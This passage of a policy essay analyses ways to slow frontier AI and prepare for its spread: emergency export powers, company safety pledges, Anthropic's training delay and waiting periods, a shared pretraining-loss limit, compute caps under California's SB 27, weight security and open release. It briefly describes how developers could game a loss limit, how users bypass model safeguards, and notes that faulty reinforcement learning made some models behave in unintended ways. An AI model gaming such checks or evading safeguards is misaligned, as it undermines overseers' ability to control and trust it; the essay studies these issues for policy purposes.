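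Courts can check whether an official had the authority to act, but usually not within 18 days, so the controls in the June letter would have been gone before a judge could hear an ordinary lawsuit over them. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agencies. A better emergency power would let an order take effect at once, but require the government to publish its reasons within days and defend them before a judge within about two weeks. The government could show classified evidence to the judge in private. A court might lift a necessary restriction, and companies could not be sure of the rule until the hearing, but two weeks of uncertainty is a small drawback given how broad the power is.

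### Company promises as a stopgap

Companies can commit to rules faster than any government can impose them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California made such frameworks compulsory 19 months later. In that case, the promise served in place of a law until there was one, and it gave legislators a model to copy.

Other promises have not lasted long enough. In September 2023 Anthropic said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on. The promise had lasted 29 months, about as long as it takes to pass a state law, and it ended about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld that model anyway, but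 nobody outside the company could have relied on it to do so.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy. The law requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework, even to lower its own standards, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under California's November recommendations, the state would set minimum standards instead.

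Until then, a joint promise would be more likely to hold than separate ones. On 4 September, Scott Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact would answer Anthropic's argument among its members, because each would know that the others had accepted the same limits. It would be more credible if members let outsiders check their compliance and gave several months' notice before leaving, so that legislators would at least know how long they had to replace it.

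## Ways to delay wide access and prepare for it

Faster lawmaking shortens the rule delay, *R*. Developers and governments can also gain time by delaying the first system with a dangerous capability (*A*₁) or by lengthening the diffusion lag, *L*. Preparation, such as fixing software flaws or stockpiling protective equipment, doesn't change when the capability arrives or becomes widely available, but it reduces the harm once many people have it.

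### Why a six-week delay gains only a few days

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision.

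Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

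The effect is small because the company's research continues while the training run is delayed. If the run would have taken 100 days and training methods become six times as efficient each year, then after a six-week delay they are about 23% more efficient, and the same chips can produce an equally good model in 81 days. The model is then 23 days late instead of 42. In the meantime, the company can use the idle chips for experiments or for reinforcement learning on an older model. Lifland's estimate is even lower, probably because it concerns more distant capabilities, which depend on all the research done before then, and nearly all of that research continues despite the delay.

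Competitors reduce the effect further. A delay at one company postpones *A*₁ only if that company would have been first, and by no more than its lead over the next company.

Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, the move may matter more than the six-week pause because it slows capabilities research.

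Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a waiting period set by law, initially 60 to 90 days. Such a rule delays the use of each new model in building the next, so Lifland expects more from it.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
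|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain and assume that AI will do much of the research. If AI contributes less than the AI Futures Project expects, a waiting period will cause less delay, though there will also be less acceleration to offset.

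Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than that lead allows. He would pause research now while negotiating with China. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier paper from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer methods to steal. The size of this effect would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows that.

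### A shared limit on training loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that several companies could adopt together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues for comparing developers' models by pretraining loss. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 0.69 means that *p* is typically about one half.

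Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI since February 2026, the loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier pace. Companies would therefore need to agree on the limit well before any came close to it.

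Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, one of which is that it does not register gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives his example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

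Kaplan also says that a developer could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. His remaining objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Even honest companies could not directly compare their models' loss per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2, the one that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 0.6 per token and the one that splits it into three has 0.4. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

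Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. It may also be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

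Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better methods that their companies could not yet use in a large run. A company could then catch up quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit rose, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because the delay is a loss overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. That seems right for a limit that companies raise gradually, but an agreement likely to collapse suddenly would be much riskier.

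### Caps on computing power for research

A cap on research compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as the training runs that use them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log every job on its chips, including who started it and how many chip-hours it took. The company would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the shares. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%, so the company can keep earning money from its chips.

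Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, but only with measures well beyond basic logging. A company could cheat by labelling capabilities work as safety research or by outsourcing it. To deter mislabelling, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with few exceptions. Competitors could then use any capabilities research that a company had labelled as safety work.

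A percentage cap also allows more research compute as companies buy more chips. Cutting the research share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute 3.3-fold. If the company's total compute triples every year, research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months. That is still far less than it would have been without the cap, but to keep it at the lower level, a regulator would have to keep reducing the percentage.

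California may be the first government to try this. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. From 1 April 2027 it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and impose a waiting period like Anthropic's. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. It covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). From July 2027 it would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of progress in other ways.

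Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, hope it could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". Their main concern is that the cap and the waiting period exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with those. If methods improve sixfold a year, a new model just below that threshold would match one that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP about seven months earlier, or 10²⁶ FLOP about 15 months earlier. A waiting period of several months would therefore do little if leading models take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for new small models to beat the older, larger ones that the waiting period would allow.

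The timetable is also a problem. California's fastest law on frontier models took 12 months from introduction until its first duty took effect, and SB 27 allows less than four. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, so starting in April 2027 would require an exception, such as an urgency vote of two-thirds in each house. Independent checks of the companies' compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, so the state would have to trust the companies' own figures until then.

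### Keeping a finished model scarce

Once a company has a dangerous model, the diffusion lag depends on the fastest route by which others can get the same capability:

*L* = min(release, theft, distillation, independent development)

Suppose the company does not plan to release its model, but thieves could take the weights after two months, a rival could distil the model after five, and another developer could publish an equally good one after seven. Security that prevents the theft would extend the lag before wide access from two months to five. Preventing distillation as well would extend it to seven. Nothing the company does to its own model would extend the lag beyond that.

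In a staged release, a company gives access to a few trusted users first and widens it step by step. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends the practice because the company can see how people use the model while the group is small, and everyone else has time to prepare. The company can also reverse any step short of publishing the weights.

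Access checks can fail at each of these stages. Users find prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and resellers pass on accounts that a company granted to someone else. The checks still make misuse harder, and a company can tighten them when it discovers a problem.

Weight security is meant to keep a model's weights inside the company. One useful measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief who could send out 10 megabytes a second without setting off an alarm would need 28 hours to steal it, but at 100 kilobytes a second the theft would take almost four months. An employee could avoid the limit by carrying out a storage device, so the company also has to restrict who can reach the machines.

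### Using the delay to prepare

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to an AI-related harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy concentrates on the first two steps. They argue that this becomes less practical as costs fall and the number of developers grows, that safeguards on models fail, and that restrictions also block useful work. For example, keeping virology out of a model so that it can't help terrorists also prevents it from helping medical students with the subject.

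They therefore call for more "adaptation", which means reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it. Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, which makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive; defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding; or remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. The table gives examples for two risks. The hacking examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, and most of the biological ones from Toner and from Kapoor and Narayanan, whose arguments follow.

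| | Hacking of vital services | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers across borders | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | AI tools that find and fix flaws | Vaccines that work against many related viruses |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Early detection, stocks of protective equipment, rapid vaccine production |

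Preparation doesn't happen quickly by itself. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood. Someone has to identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works, then repeat this as the technology changes.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains when this work should happen. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In the symbols used here, it lasts *F* + *L* months if the forecast comes *F* months before the first system. If preparation takes *T* months, it is complete in time when

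*T* < *F* + *L*

Better forecasts therefore help as much as longer delays. This is partly why Toner supports testing whether models help people make biological weapons. She thinks the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens has already begun.

Toner opposes trying to keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that controls on AI misuse would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. Toner accepts temporary restrictions that lengthen the buffer before wide access. She does not apply the argument to loss of control, where people have much less experience of adapting.

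The buffer can also end without warning. Toner mentions that someone could discover a technique that suddenly made already released models much better at hacking. For some dangers, particularly in biology, preparation may never be good enough. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, advise governments to respond to such capabilities early, if necessary by controlling access to compute more tightly. In those cases the delay is valuable in itself, and extending it is worth greater drawbacks.

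### What Project Glasswing achieved in seven months

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, was an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. From April 2026, its partners had about seven months to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level in November.

The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine reported the count that month in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. If the 217 fixes took seven months, fixing the rest at the same pace would take about 13 years.

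That projection is too gloomy. Many reports were probably recent, and the ledger may lag behind actual repairs or omit fixes that partners made to their own products. Attackers also exploit only a small share of known flaws, so maintainers can start with the most dangerous ones. But by these figures, the work piled up with maintainers. A model can search thousands of programs at once, while a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the repair. Money and staff for maintainers would probably have done more good by November than an even better model for finding flaws.

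Even a complete set of repairs would have done little against the attacks that increased in the autumn, because most of them exploited familiar weaknesses. The hospitals and small firms at risk needed help installing existing updates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. They admit that this requires action from Congress, many agencies and thousands of organisations, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This helps explain why governments turn to restrictions first.

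### The case for open release

Supporters of open-weight models see wide access as a protection, and also think that restrictions are futile. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can search its own systems for flaws without sending patient data to another company, and nobody can take the model away. Anthropic's customers lacked that assurance in June 2026, when a government letter led the company to disable two models in a single day. Researchers can also examine an open model's inner workings and test the developer's claims about it. Bernardi and colleagues, who also want developers to release models in stages, list other benefits, including more innovation, less market concentration and a wider distribution of decision-making power.

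Kapoor and Narayanan also argue from liberty that restricting a tool burdens its makers and honest users instead of the people who commit crimes with it. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Programs that find software flaws automatically, far faster than any person can, have also been free to download for years. They became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does.

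These examples are good evidence that secrecy isn't always safer, but weaker evidence about the first months after a new capability appears. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recall a period in the internet's early years when attackers had the advantage and 15-year-olds could take major websites offline. Biology may also have no equivalent of a software update. Open release has already caused harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite the use of openly released models to make sexual images of people without their consent and child abuse material.

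One drawback of giving a few defenders early access is that the company or government choosing them also decides who must wait. The 50 Glasswing partners were a sensible choice because they build or maintain important software, but a small hospital had to rely on their work reaching it in time. The longer such an arrangement lasts, the more commercial and political power it gives to those who decide who gets access.

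Any capable developer can also end the delay for everyone by publishing a comparable model. After Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview no longer kept that level of hacking ability scarce. The restrictions still prevented misuse of Mythos Preview, but they also kept it from defenders who might have preferred it to the Chinese model. A government that asks a company to hold back a model should therefore watch for the first open equivalent and be ready to lift the restriction when it appears.

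The case for open release is convincing for most models, because they add little to what people can already download. It is weakest for the first model that gives many people a new way to cause serious harm. The public loses relatively little if the developer withholds that model's weights for a few months, provided that defenders, including small ones, get early access and the developer says in advance when it will review the decision. If nobody uses those months to fix anything, the public goes without the weights and is no safer when the restriction ends.
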